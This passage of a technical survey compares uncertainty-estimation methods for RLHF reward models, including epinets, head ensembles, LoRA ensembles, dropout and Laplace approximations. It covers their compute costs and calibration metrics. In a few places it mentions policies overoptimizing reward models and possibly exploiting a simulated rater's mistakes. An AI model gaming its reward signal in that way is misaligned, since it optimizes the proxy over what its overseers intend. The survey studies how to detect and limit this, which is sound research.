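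In the linear case, D sets the number of independent random directions, and the standard deviation is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{2D}$, which is 25% for D = 8 and 13% for D = 30. Drawing more indices doesn't reduce this error, so drawing 1,000 indices from an epinet is not as good as having 1,000 ensemble members.

### First tests on images and text

Osband and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, froze them, and added an epinet with D = 30. Its joint log loss was far lower than that of an ensemble of 100 complete networks, while accuracy and marginal loss barely changed. However, part of the epinet's prior function read the raw image, so it could respond to differences that the classifier's embedding had lost. An epinet that reads only a language model's embedding cannot respond to differences lost in that embedding.

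Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of an epinet on a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned BERT (about 100 million parameters) on the classification tasks of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. At each step, they looked at 40 unlabeled examples and requested labels for the four whose predicted probabilities varied most across indices. On average, the model matched a well-tuned baseline trained on all the data while using half as many labels.

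The benefit came from how the examples were chosen. When they were chosen at random, BERT with an epinet did much worse and on many tasks did not reach the baseline. Picking examples by the entropy of the marginal prediction also stopped helping early on the largest task examined closely, probably because it kept selecting ambiguous examples. Deep ensembles and dropout also saved a substantial number of labels, so the main argument for the epinet is that it needs less compute. These tasks had fixed classes, and nobody optimized a policy against the predictions.

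### From a random vector to numbered heads

An ensemble of heads is the same idea with a discrete index. Suppose $\xi$ has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. The product $m^\top\xi$ then just picks out one of the D outputs. If a separate small network produces each output, and each has its own fixed prior function, the epinet has become an ensemble of D heads:

$$r(x,y,k) = h_0(z) + h_k(\mathrm{sg}[z]) + p_k(\mathrm{sg}[z]), \qquad k=1,\dots,D.$$

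Here $h_0$ gives the ordinary reward, $h_k$ is trained and $p_k$ is fixed. With normally distributed indices, an epinet mixes its outputs using random weights instead of picking one. The version with numbered heads is easier to inspect because each head gives a complete estimate of the reward and the developer trains it separately.

### Ten heads on Gemini Nano

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) applied this to preferences by putting ten small heads on a frozen Gemini Nano, one of Google's smaller language models. Instead of prior functions, they used a penalty that kept each head's weights close to their random initial values. This penalty suits small heads better than it suits LoRA adapters.

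For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and an algorithm chose two of them to compare. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the rater. Its choices were noisy, and when given the same pair twice, it chose the same response only about 62% of the time. Gemini Nano stayed fixed throughout. To measure progress, Dwaracherla and colleagues used the learned reward model for best-of-100 sampling and had the simulated rater compare the selected responses with ordinary Gemini Nano responses.

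Infomax and double Thompson sampling use the uncertainty in different ways. Infomax picks the pair of responses whose preference probability varies most between heads. Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then repeats this with other heads until it finds a different response. In tests, infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting responses that were uncertain but clearly not the best.

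Double Thompson sampling performed best overall. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance of random pair selection after 30,000. It also beat the best method without uncertainty estimates, which favored responses with high predicted rewards. After 40,000 comparisons, the ten heads had a similar marginal loss to a single-head model but a much lower joint loss, so their disagreement carried information about what the model had yet to learn.

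### A hundred heads on a 9-billion-parameter model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) trained the policy as well as the reward model, starting both from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The reward model had one main head, 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trained networks, which together increased its parameter count by well under 5%. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback.

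The algorithm worked through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, the 100 heads gave 100 probabilities that the rater would prefer one response. The pair with the largest variance went to the simulated rater.
3. The main head and the backbone learned from the new labels. Then each of the 100 trained networks learned from them separately, with the backbone frozen. The prior networks never learned.
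4. The policy learned from the updated reward model, and the next batch began.

The prior networks have fixed weights, but their output for the same response can still change during training because the backbone changes.

For one prompt, which asked whether a passage was positive or negative, the variance was smallest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and largest for "positive" and "Neutral." Asghari and colleagues made these selections with the initial reward model, before training it on any labels, so the variance came entirely from random networks applied to the embeddings. It was already a useful guide to which responses differed in meaning.

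The policy learned to make a response $y$ more likely than an alternative $y'$ according to the signal

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$, called an affirmative nudge, makes the push towards the better response slightly stronger than the push away from the worse one. Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. Stopping early could also prevent this, and a lower learning rate could delay it, but both gave a worse policy. A KL penalty kept the policy near a moving average of its own recent weights, which limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move.

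With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF, the conventional method, reached with 200,000. Both win rates were measured against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the starting policy, then fits the reward model, then trains the policy.

This is the strongest evidence that small heads give useful uncertainty at billion-parameter scale. Its main weakness is that the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would also have scored well. Asghari and colleagues also say they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

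### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The tenfold reduction in labels comes from online training and uncertainty together. To separate the two, Asghari and colleagues ran an online version that updated the reward model and policy after every batch in the same way, including the nudge, but sent the rater two of the 16 responses chosen at random. This version did better than offline RLHF, and adding uncertainty improved it further. They describe both gains as enormous but don't report how many labels each one saves, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold reduction comes from uncertainty.

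Even the comparison between the two online versions is slightly confounded, because the policy update also uses the pair sent to the rater. Picking pairs that differ in meaning could therefore help the policy directly, in addition to producing better labels.

The method's strong results are also slightly surprising, since it is essentially infomax, which lost to double Thompson sampling in the earlier study. Infomax may have done better this time because the responses came from a policy that kept improving, so it would have wasted fewer labels on bad responses.

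Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Their training set had 200,000 prompts, with one comparison each. For each method, they fitted the win rate after n labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

and then extended the curves. The gain at n labels is proportional to $n^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two exponents $b$. Getting from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million takes a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. A small error in the fit makes a large difference, and the curves may not keep their shape that far out.

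### Collecting labels and penalizing rewards

All of this evidence is about which labels to collect. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used the heads' disagreement to choose questions for the rater, but not to lower the reward of uncertain responses.

No published work appears to use an epinet to penalize uncertain rewards. Other recent papers also use epinets to select data or content, or to adapt models. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) uses one in Meta's system for recommending new content. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) and *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) use them to select training examples. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) treats the functions an epinet produces at different indices as competing hypotheses and reweights them.

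Work on penalties has used estimates other than those from epinets. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks a method that takes fewer resources than an ensemble and can be added to any trained reward model. An epinet fits that description, but the paper uses a different method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose embeddings are unusual compared with those of the starting policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a separately trained estimate in best-of-n sampling. The mathematics does not rule out using an epinet. The formula in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, accepts any estimate of a reward's uncertainty.

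Still, a developer can't reuse the uncertainty measure that worked for choosing comparisons to label, unchanged, as a penalty. Suppose that one response's reward lead over another has a standard deviation of 1 across heads. If the mean lead is 0, heads one standard deviation to either side give preference probabilities of 27% and 73%. If the mean lead is 5, they give 98.2% and 99.8%. Infomax would skip the second comparison because its label would add little information. A penalty should treat both leads as equally uncertain, especially since an overoptimized policy produces responses with very high rewards.

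The scale of the standard deviations is also a problem. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 for their heads and kept whichever worked best for each way of choosing pairs. Multiplying every standard deviation by ten doesn't change which rewards are most uncertain, but it makes a penalty proportional to the standard deviation ten times as large. For responses far from the training data, the scale is mostly the developer's choice, so the developer would have to set it again on held-out data before subtracting such a penalty from a reward.

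## What each method costs on an 8-billion-parameter model

The compute needed for an uncertainty estimate depends mainly on how many times the backbone runs. This section compares the methods on 500-token responses, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and an embedding width of 4,096. At 2 bytes per weight, the model's weights take up 16 GB.

For every token, the backbone uses nearly every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition. Scoring one response therefore takes about

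$$2\times(8\times10^9)\times 500 = 8\times10^{12}$$

operations. This leaves out the prompt, which lengthens every backbone pass in the same proportion, and the attention between tokens, which adds less than 2% at this length.

### Training

Training on a response takes about three times as much computation as scoring it. Scoring needs only a forward pass, while training adds a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation, because it computes gradients for both the weights and each layer's outputs. One full fine-tuning run on 60,000 comparisons, or 120,000 responses, takes $2.9\times10^{18}$ operations, and a deep ensemble of five models needs five such runs.

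Training a LoRA adapter takes about two-thirds of the computation of a full run, even though the adapter is small. Gradients still have to pass back through the frozen layers, so LoRA skips only the gradients for the backbone's weights. Training eight adapters takes as much computation as 5.3 full runs, slightly more than training five complete models.

What LoRA does save is memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit copy and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. That makes 128 GB for this model, before counting activations. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 weights for every input and every output of the matrix it modifies. In a typical 8-billion-parameter design, the inputs and outputs of one layer's seven matrices add up to 81,920, so an adapter on all of them has

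$$16\times 81{,}920\times 32 \approx 42\text{ million}$$

parameters. This is 0.5% of the model, in line with the "often less than 1%" that Zhai and colleagues give for LoRA. Training one adapter takes 0.7 GB on top of the 16 GB for the frozen backbone.

The singular value decompositions in Zhai and colleagues' diversity term need not slow training much. The singular values of each stack $\mathbf{A}$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top$, which is only 128 by 128 for eight adapters of rank 16. Forming these products for all 224 stacks takes about $4\times10^{10}$ operations per training step, or 0.5% of one backbone pass over one response.

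Methods with a frozen backbone take much less compute to train. The developer runs the backbone once over the 120,000 responses, which takes a third of the compute of a full training run, and saves the embeddings, which take up 1 GB. The heads can then train without the backbone in memory. If the backbone has not yet learned to predict preferences, training it first adds one full run.

Searching for good settings multiplies these differences. For each backbone, *RewardUQ* tried nine combinations of settings for its LoRA ensemble, or 72 adapters in total, and 27 combinations for dropout. On the 8-billion-parameter model, searches of that size would take as much compute as 48 full runs for the ensemble and 27 for dropout. With a frozen backbone, the compute stays near a third of a run because every setting can use the same saved embeddings.

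*RewardUQ* tested frozen-backbone methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion because of their computational demands. The experiments ran on four Nvidia GH200 GPUs with 378 GB of total memory. A full run on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have fit in memory, so computing time seems to have been more of a limit than memory.

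### Storing and running five complete models

The weights of five complete models take up 80 GB, which would fill the memory of the largest Nvidia A100 GPU. Scoring a response with all five models takes five passes, or $4\times10^{13}$ operations.

A developer can use such an ensemble without keeping all its members in GPU memory by loading one member, scoring a whole batch of responses with it, and then loading the next. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* calls these ensembles impractical for large models on the grounds that all the members have to stay in memory during policy training. Copying a 16 GB member from a server's main memory at 25 GB per second takes 0.6 seconds. At the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, scoring 1,024 responses takes 26 seconds, so the copying adds about 2%. With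 64 responses, it adds nearly 40%.

Alternatively, the developer can keep the total size fixed and make the members smaller. The same paper compares a single 7-billion-parameter reward model with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. At 16 GB, each member of a five-model ensemble would have 1.6 billion parameters. This saves memory and computation, but Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models are easier to overoptimize.

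### Eight adapters, eight passes

Eight rank-16 adapters take 0.7 GB at 16 bits, so the LoRA ensemble fits in 16.7 GB, including the 16 GB backbone. It needs eight backbone passes per response, or $6.4\times10^{13}$ operations, which is 60% more than five complete models need. The adapters add about 0.5% to the operation count.

The eight passes can run as one batch. The software copies the response eight times, multiplies all the copies by the shared weights at once, and applies a different adapter to each copy. The number of operations stays the same, but the GPU reads the 16 GB of shared weights once instead of eight times.

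Batching the adapters saves the most time when the GPU is otherwise processing few tokens at once. An A100 reads about 2 trillion bytes per second, so reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for 500 tokens takes 26 milliseconds. Reading takes longer than the arithmetic only below about 150 tokens. For a single 50-token response, eight separate passes take at least 63 milliseconds, and one combined batch takes about 21. In policy training, the reward model scores dozens of long responses together, so arithmetic is already the limit and batching the adapters saves little.

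Another option is to add one adapter's product $BA$ to the backbone's weights, score the whole batch, then repeat with the next adapter. This removes the adapters' overhead during scoring. Starting each time from a clean copy of the backbone avoids the rounding errors that accumulate when adapters are repeatedly added and subtracted at 16 bits.

Putting adapters only in the upper layers reduces the arithmetic itself. If only the last eight of the 32 layers have adapters, all the members get the same output from the first 24, which have to run only once. Eight members then cost

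$$\tfrac{24}{32} + 8\times\tfrac{8}{32} = 2.75$$

passes. However, the ensemble then leaves out any uncertainty about the first 24 layers.

### Dropout can be cheap or very expensive

With dropout throughout the network, each mask requires its own pass. *RewardUQ* uses 20 masks, which takes 20 passes, or $1.6\times10^{14}$ operations, per response. The method stores only one set of weights but needs four times as much arithmetic per response as a deep ensemble of five models.

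If the mask applies only to the embedding before a linear reward head, the backbone runs once, and computing the exact variance takes about ten thousand operations.

*RewardUQ* instead places dropout just before the vocabulary layer of a policy trained with DPO and uses the implicit reward. The backbone again runs once for all the masks, but the vocabulary layer has to run for every mask and every token, because a token's probability depends on the scores of all the other tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, one mask takes

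$$2\times4{,}096\times128{,}000\times500 = 5.2\times10^{11}$$

operations, and 20 masks take $1.0\times10^{13}$, more than the backbone pass itself. The cost is proportional to the size of the vocabulary, and some models have much larger ones. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open Google models, lists 256,128 tokens, which would double the figure.

The scores for 500 tokens under one mask take 256 MB at 32 bits. Processing all 20 masks together would need 5 GB, so it is better to process a few at a time. The implicit reward also requires the reference policy's probabilities, which adds another 16 GB of weights and another backbone pass. If reinforcement learning uses the same reference policy for its KL penalty, training already includes that pass.

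### One pass and a small calculation

The last-layer Laplace approximation uses a Hessian with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes up 67 MB at 32-bit precision. The developer inverts it once, before policy training begins. Computing the variance of a response's reward then takes about $3.4\times10^7$ operations, roughly 1/240,000 of the backbone pass.

Building the Hessian also takes little compute. With saved embeddings, adding up the products for all 60,000 comparisons takes $2\times10^{12}$ operations, a quarter of the number needed to score one response. This weakens the case for leaving the slopes out of the Hessian, as Das and colleagues and *RewardUQ* did to save computation. Even recomputing the full sum 1,000 times while collecting data would take only as many operations as scoring 250 responses. If the backbone also changes between updates, the embeddings need recomputing whether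 or not the Hessian includes the slopes.

With Laplace-LoRA, computing the gradient for each response adds about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the software has to keep every layer's outputs in memory until that computation finishes.

Small heads differ a lot in size. The 20 heads in *RewardUQ* have two hidden layers of 128 units each. At an embedding width of 4,096, they have 10.8 million parameters in total and add $2.2\times10^7$ operations per response, slightly fewer than the Laplace variance requires.

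The heads that Asghari and colleagues describe are much larger. The main head and the 100 trained networks each have two hidden layers of 1,024 units, while the 100 fixed networks each have two of 256. With a backbone width of 4,096, they have 641 million parameters together and take up 1.3 GB at 16 bits. They add $1.3\times10^9$ operations per response, or 0.02% of a backbone pass. An ensemble of 100 complete models would need 1,600 backbone passes to score 16 responses to a prompt, rather than 16.

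These published sizes do not match the claim by Asghari and colleagues that the uncertainty components add well under 5% to the parameter count. For the backbone they cite *Gemma 2*, which lists a width of 3,584 and 9.24 billion parameters for the 9-billion-parameter model. At that width, the 200 trained and fixed networks have about 571 million parameters, or 6.2% of the model. If the trained networks had hidden layers of 256 units like the fixed ones, the total would be about 2%, so one of the published widths may be a mistake. Either way, the effect on running time is negligible.

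An epinet with a continuous index needs fewer parameters because the same network handles every index value. Suppose its trained and fixed parts each have two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the index has 30 entries. The two parts have 10.6 million parameters in total, but the developer has to run both once for each index drawn. A hundred draws take $2.1\times10^9$ operations, more than the 200 separate networks take.

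### What the extra passes do to a training step

Scoring is only one part of policy training, so eight times as many reward passes do not make training eight times slower. If scoring takes a fraction $f$ of a training step with one reward pass, then with K passes the step takes

$$1+(K-1)f$$

times as long.

Lower limits on the time for each part of the step give a rough value for $f$, the reward pass's share of the total. Take a policy with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO and a KL penalty on A100s at peak speed. Generation is slow because the policy has to reread all its weights for each new token. Generating 64 responses of 500 tokens together takes about 3.9 seconds, or 61 milliseconds per response. The reward pass takes 26 milliseconds, the reference policy another 26, and the policy update 77. The total is 190 milliseconds, so $f$ is about 14%. Five reward passes make the step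 about 1.5 times as long, and eight nearly double it.

The fraction $f$ is much larger when the reward model is bigger than the policy. RLHF for Gemma 2 used a reward model an order of magnitude larger than the policy. With an 80-billion-parameter reward model in this example, scoring would take about 61% of the step, and five passes would make the step 3.4 times as long. Five complete models of that size would occupy 800 GB.

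Extra passes matter less when training is slow. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* reports that reward modeling took about one day and PPO about two on eight A100s, with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models. At that speed, training five reward models one after another would take about five days. If each of the 1,500 PPO steps used 64 new responses, each response took about 14 seconds of one GPU's time, more than 70 times the ideal 190 milliseconds.

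The paper's timings suggest that querying every adapter for every response would not be a serious bottleneck in its setup, although the paper warns that it can easily become one. Even at a tenth of peak speed, a reward pass over 500 tokens takes about a quarter of a second, so four additional passes would lengthen the run by about 7%. This estimate is rough because the paper does not split its PPO time into generation, scoring and updates, but it suggests that the methods that need less compute save the most time where the rest of the training is already efficient.

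### Scoring only some of the responses

In best-of-n sampling, most responses may not need an uncertainty estimate. Suppose one ensemble member supplies the reward and the others only determine how much to subtract from it. The developer scores every response with the first member, then checks uncertainty from the highest reward down. If the top two rewards, 3.0 and 2.6, fall to 1.8 and 2.3 after the subtraction, a third response with a reward of 2.1 cannot beat 2.3, and neither can any response below it. With 100 responses and eight passes for each full estimate, stopping after ten responses takes 170 passes instead of 800.

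This shortcut picks the same response as checking every response would, provided the subtracted amount is never negative. It doesn't work if the reward is the mean of all the members, because computing the mean requires a pass through every member.

In GRPO, each response's reward affects the group average, so leaving some responses unpenalized changes the training signal for the whole group. A developer who only wants to monitor uncertainty can run all eight members on a random sample of responses. A 5% sample adds an average of 0.35 passes per response.

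### The costs side by side

Values in the training column are relative to one full fine-tuning run and exclude the hyperparameter search. Values of 0.3 assume a frozen backbone that already predicts preferences well. Added operations are those beyond a single reward pass. The last column is based on the ideal GRPO step, with one reward pass set to 1.

| Method | Training | Stored memory | Backbone passes per response | Added operations per response | Length of training step |
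|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no uncertainty | 1 | 16 GB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 80 GB | 5 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1.5 |
| LoRA ensemble, 8 members | 5.3 | 16.7 GB | 8 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 2.0 |
| Dropout throughout, 20 masks | 1 | 16 GB | 20 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 |
| Dropout before the vocabulary layer, 20 masks | 1.3 | 32 GB with reference policy | 1, plus 1 for reference policy | 1.0 × 10¹³, plus reference pass | 1.2 if the KL penalty shares the reference pass |
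| Dropout before a linear reward head, exact variance | 0.3 | 16 GB | 1 | about 10⁴ | 1.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.3 | 16.1 GB | 1 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 1.0 |
| 20 small heads | 0.3 | 16.0 GB | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 1.0 |
| 100 trained and 100 fixed networks, plus main head | 0.3 | 17.3 GB | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 1.0 |
| Epinet, 100 index draws | 0.3 | 16.0 GB | 1 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.0 |

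## Checking calibration

An uncertainty estimate that takes 20 backbone passes can be worse than one that takes a single pass. Developers usually test estimates on held-out comparisons, pairs of responses that the reward model has not trained on, each with a rater's choice. Some of these tests evaluate only the rewards, so a reward model can do well on them even if its uncertainty is useless for computing a penalty.

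### Accuracy and the size of the leads

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the rater's chosen response the higher reward. It doesn't depend on the size of the difference, so a model that scores all chosen responses 0.01 higher than the rejected ones is exactly as accurate as one that scores them 5 higher.

The expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the leads have the right size. The sigmoid turns each lead into a predicted probability that the first response wins. The developer sorts the pairs into M bins by this probability and compares predictions with results in each bin:

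$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m-\bar p_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs fall into bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average prediction, and $f_m$ is the share of them in which the first response won. If a bin contains a fifth of the pairs and has an average prediction of 80% but an actual win rate of 65%, it adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the ECE.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, which distorts this calculation. For example, if a perfectly calibrated reward model gives one response a 70% chance in each of 100 pairs, raters choose that response in 70 pairs and the other in 30. When the chosen response is always listed first, the model's prediction for the first response is 70% in 70 pairs and 30% in the other 30, but the first response is the chosen one every time. The ECE is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, when it should be zero.

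Counting every pair in both orders fixes this. The swapped copies add 30 losses to the 70% bin and 70 losses to the 30% bin, so the win rates become 70% and 30%, as predicted. But the copies contain no new information, so any error bar on the ECE has to be computed from the original number of pairs.

A model can have a low ECE even if its predictions are useless. When each pair is counted in both orders, the first response wins exactly half the time, so a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) raise this objection in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* and judge methods by log loss and the Brier score instead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, while a calibrated model that always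 predicts either 80% or 20% scores 0.16.

Chance also keeps the ECE above zero. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 on average, because the win rate in each bin is slightly off by chance and the ECE uses absolute differences, which don't cancel out. A difference of 0.01 between two methods therefore means very little on a test set of this size.

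The probabilities have to come from differences in reward, because the Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of the rewards undetermined. Agnihotri and Kapoor tried applying the sigmoid to single rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and reading the result as the probability that an answer was correct. This gave 90% where the true rate was 47%.

ECE doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, even when the score is good. If half of the pairs in the 70% bin should have been at 90% and the other half at 50%, the errors cancel and the bin looks perfect. The 3- and 4-billion-parameter reward models in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) output a confidence alongside each preference probability. Hong and colleagues use ECE to test whether the model's preferences follow the mix of preferences in a set of example comparisons,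 but this doesn't test the confidence. They also prove that the loss for a single pair is lowest at a confidence that depends on the prior and the number of examples but not on the pair itself. It's therefore unclear whether the confidence would be lower for an unfamiliar response.

### Bounds that nothing can violate

*RewardUQ* adds a check on the uncertainty. It places an upper and a lower bound on each reward, a fixed multiple of the uncertainty away from the estimate, and turns them into bounds on the preference probability. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts pairs by the upper bound and counts only violations:

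$$\mathrm{EBCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\max\big(f_m-\bar U_m,\,0\big),$$

where $\bar U_m$ is the average upper bound in the bin. If that average is 80% and the first response wins 85% of the time, the error in the bin is 0.05. If it wins 60% of the time, the error is zero. Lower bounds need no separate calculation, because the lower bound for one order of a pair is one minus the upper bound for the other order.

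Very wide bounds get an almost perfect score on this measure. Suppose a developer sets every uncertainty to 10 and places the bounds two uncertainties above and below each reward. For two responses with equal rewards, the lead then has bounds of −40 and 40, so the probability has bounds of practically 0 and 1. Every win rate falls between 0% and 100%, so the EBCE is practically zero even if the rewards are random numbers. A developer should therefore report the average width of the bounds next to the EBCE.

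Bounds with no width can also get a low EBCE. The upper bound then equals the prediction, so the EBCE counts only wins in excess of the prediction. For every bin where the first response wins more often than predicted, the swapped pairs form a bin where it wins less often by the same amount. The EBCE is therefore exactly half the ECE. A reward model with an ECE of 0.08 gets an EBCE of 0.04 without any uncertainty estimate.

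Interval coverage is a better check for numerical predictions. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) measures how far the share of outcomes inside 90% intervals is from 90%, which penalizes both intervals that are too wide and intervals that are too narrow. Developers can't do this with ordinary preference data, because a rater's pick doesn't show the size of one response's true lead over the other. They can do it in experiments where a gold reward model provides the true lead.

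### Whether uncertainty follows the errors

An uncertainty penalty works only if the uncertainty is larger where the estimated reward is further from the truth. In an early test, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used ensembles of complete reward models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialized head and learned from a random half of the data.

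The averaged probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. Gleave and Irving then used the 417-million-parameter ensemble to select its own training data. From every 16 random comparisons, they kept the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, until they had 4,096. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. Two other selection rules, one of which needed no ensemble, did no better.

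The selection rules might have been at fault rather than the uncertainty estimates, so Gleave and Irving measured the estimates directly. They trained an oracle, a reward model that had seen all the human data, and used its preference probabilities as ground truth. They then trained the ensembles on a smaller set of comparisons, with labels sampled from those probabilities. For each test pair, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and uncertainty as the variance of the members' probabilities.

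Gleave and Irving measured the Spearman correlation between an ensemble's uncertainty about each pair and its error on that pair. This correlation is 1 if sorting pairs by uncertainty also sorts them by error, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the members were too similar, but speculated that thousands of them might be enough.

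These numbers are less damning than they look, because even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 1. The uncertainty gives the typical size of an error, and a very uncertain reward can still happen to be right. Suppose errors are normally distributed with mean zero and the estimated variances $V$ are exactly correct. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between variance and squared error is then

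$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{3\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]-\mathbb{E}[V]^2}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.577.$$

Menet and colleagues prove this upper limit. The correlations on molecular design that they call near-perfect were between 0.47 and 0.50. The limit can be much lower when uncertainty varies little between responses. If half of the responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 2, perfect uncertainty estimates have a correlation of only 0.34.

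Gleave and Irving used a rank correlation and a different measure of error, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to their 0.36. Still, we can't infer from their result how far the ensemble was from the best possible estimate. The failure to choose useful training data is independent evidence of a noticeable gap, although all of this evidence comes from summaries and fairly small models.

A developer can estimate how strongly an ensemble's variance could correlate with its squared errors on a given dataset by treating one member's rewards as the truth. The developer computes the mean and variance of the other members' rewards, then correlates the variance with the squared errors of the mean. If the variance correlates much less with the ensemble's real squared errors, disagreement between members is a poor guide to where the ensemble is wrong.

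The result is easier to read if the developer sorts responses by uncertainty into groups of a few hundred. For each group, the developer compares the average estimated standard deviation with the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). Random variation in individual errors mostly averages out within a group. The comparison also tests whether the estimated uncertainties are the right size, which a correlation does not measure.

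### What RewardUQ compared

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, put four methods through the same tests:

- 20 small heads on a frozen backbone
- eight LoRA adapters
- dropout with an implicit reward
- a Bayesian linear head, which is a last-layer Laplace approximation with the unweighted Hessian

The backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The three training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; a Skywork dataset, with 77,000; and a dataset made for the Tulu 3 language model, with 273,000. The final tests used RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

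The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. They first required an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, then picked the settings with the highest ranking score, a measure of their own. It calls a prediction confident if the intervals between the lower and upper bounds of the two rewards do not overlap. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which $T_c$ and $F_c$ are confident, the score is

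$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha = \frac{T_c}{T+\alpha F}-\frac{F_c}{F+\alpha T}.$$

At α = 0, the score only compares the share of correct predictions that are confident with the share of wrong predictions that are confident. At α = 1, it also depends fully on how many predictions are correct. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2.

Suppose a reward model ranks 700 of 1,000 pairs correctly, 400 of them confidently, and gets 300 wrong, 60 of them confidently. Its score is

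$$\frac{400}{700+60}-\frac{60}{300+140} = 0.526-0.136 = 0.39.$$

If the same model had no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would be 0.24. With infinitely wide bounds, it would be 0.

The score can rank the wrong model higher when uncertainty is used to penalize rewards. Suppose wider bounds leave 200 confident correct predictions and 15 confident errors. The accuracy of confident predictions rises from 87% to 93%, but the score falls to 0.23, slightly below that of the model with no uncertainty. A developer who mainly wants to avoid high rewards for bad responses might well prefer the wider bounds.

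A method can also score well by giving every response the same uncertainty. If every uncertainty is 0.5 and the bounds are two uncertainties away, a prediction is confident whenever the lead is above 2. Large leads are right more often than small ones, so this could easily produce the 400 and 60 of the example. Yet subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change which response wins. None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* is a constant-uncertainty baseline, which would have shown how much of each score comes from the size of the leads.

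### Results and limits of the comparison

The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the small heads after training on UltraFeedback. The Skywork backbones made the rewards more accurate and raised the rate of confident correct predictions. They helped these two methods, which both keep the backbone frozen, the most. Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

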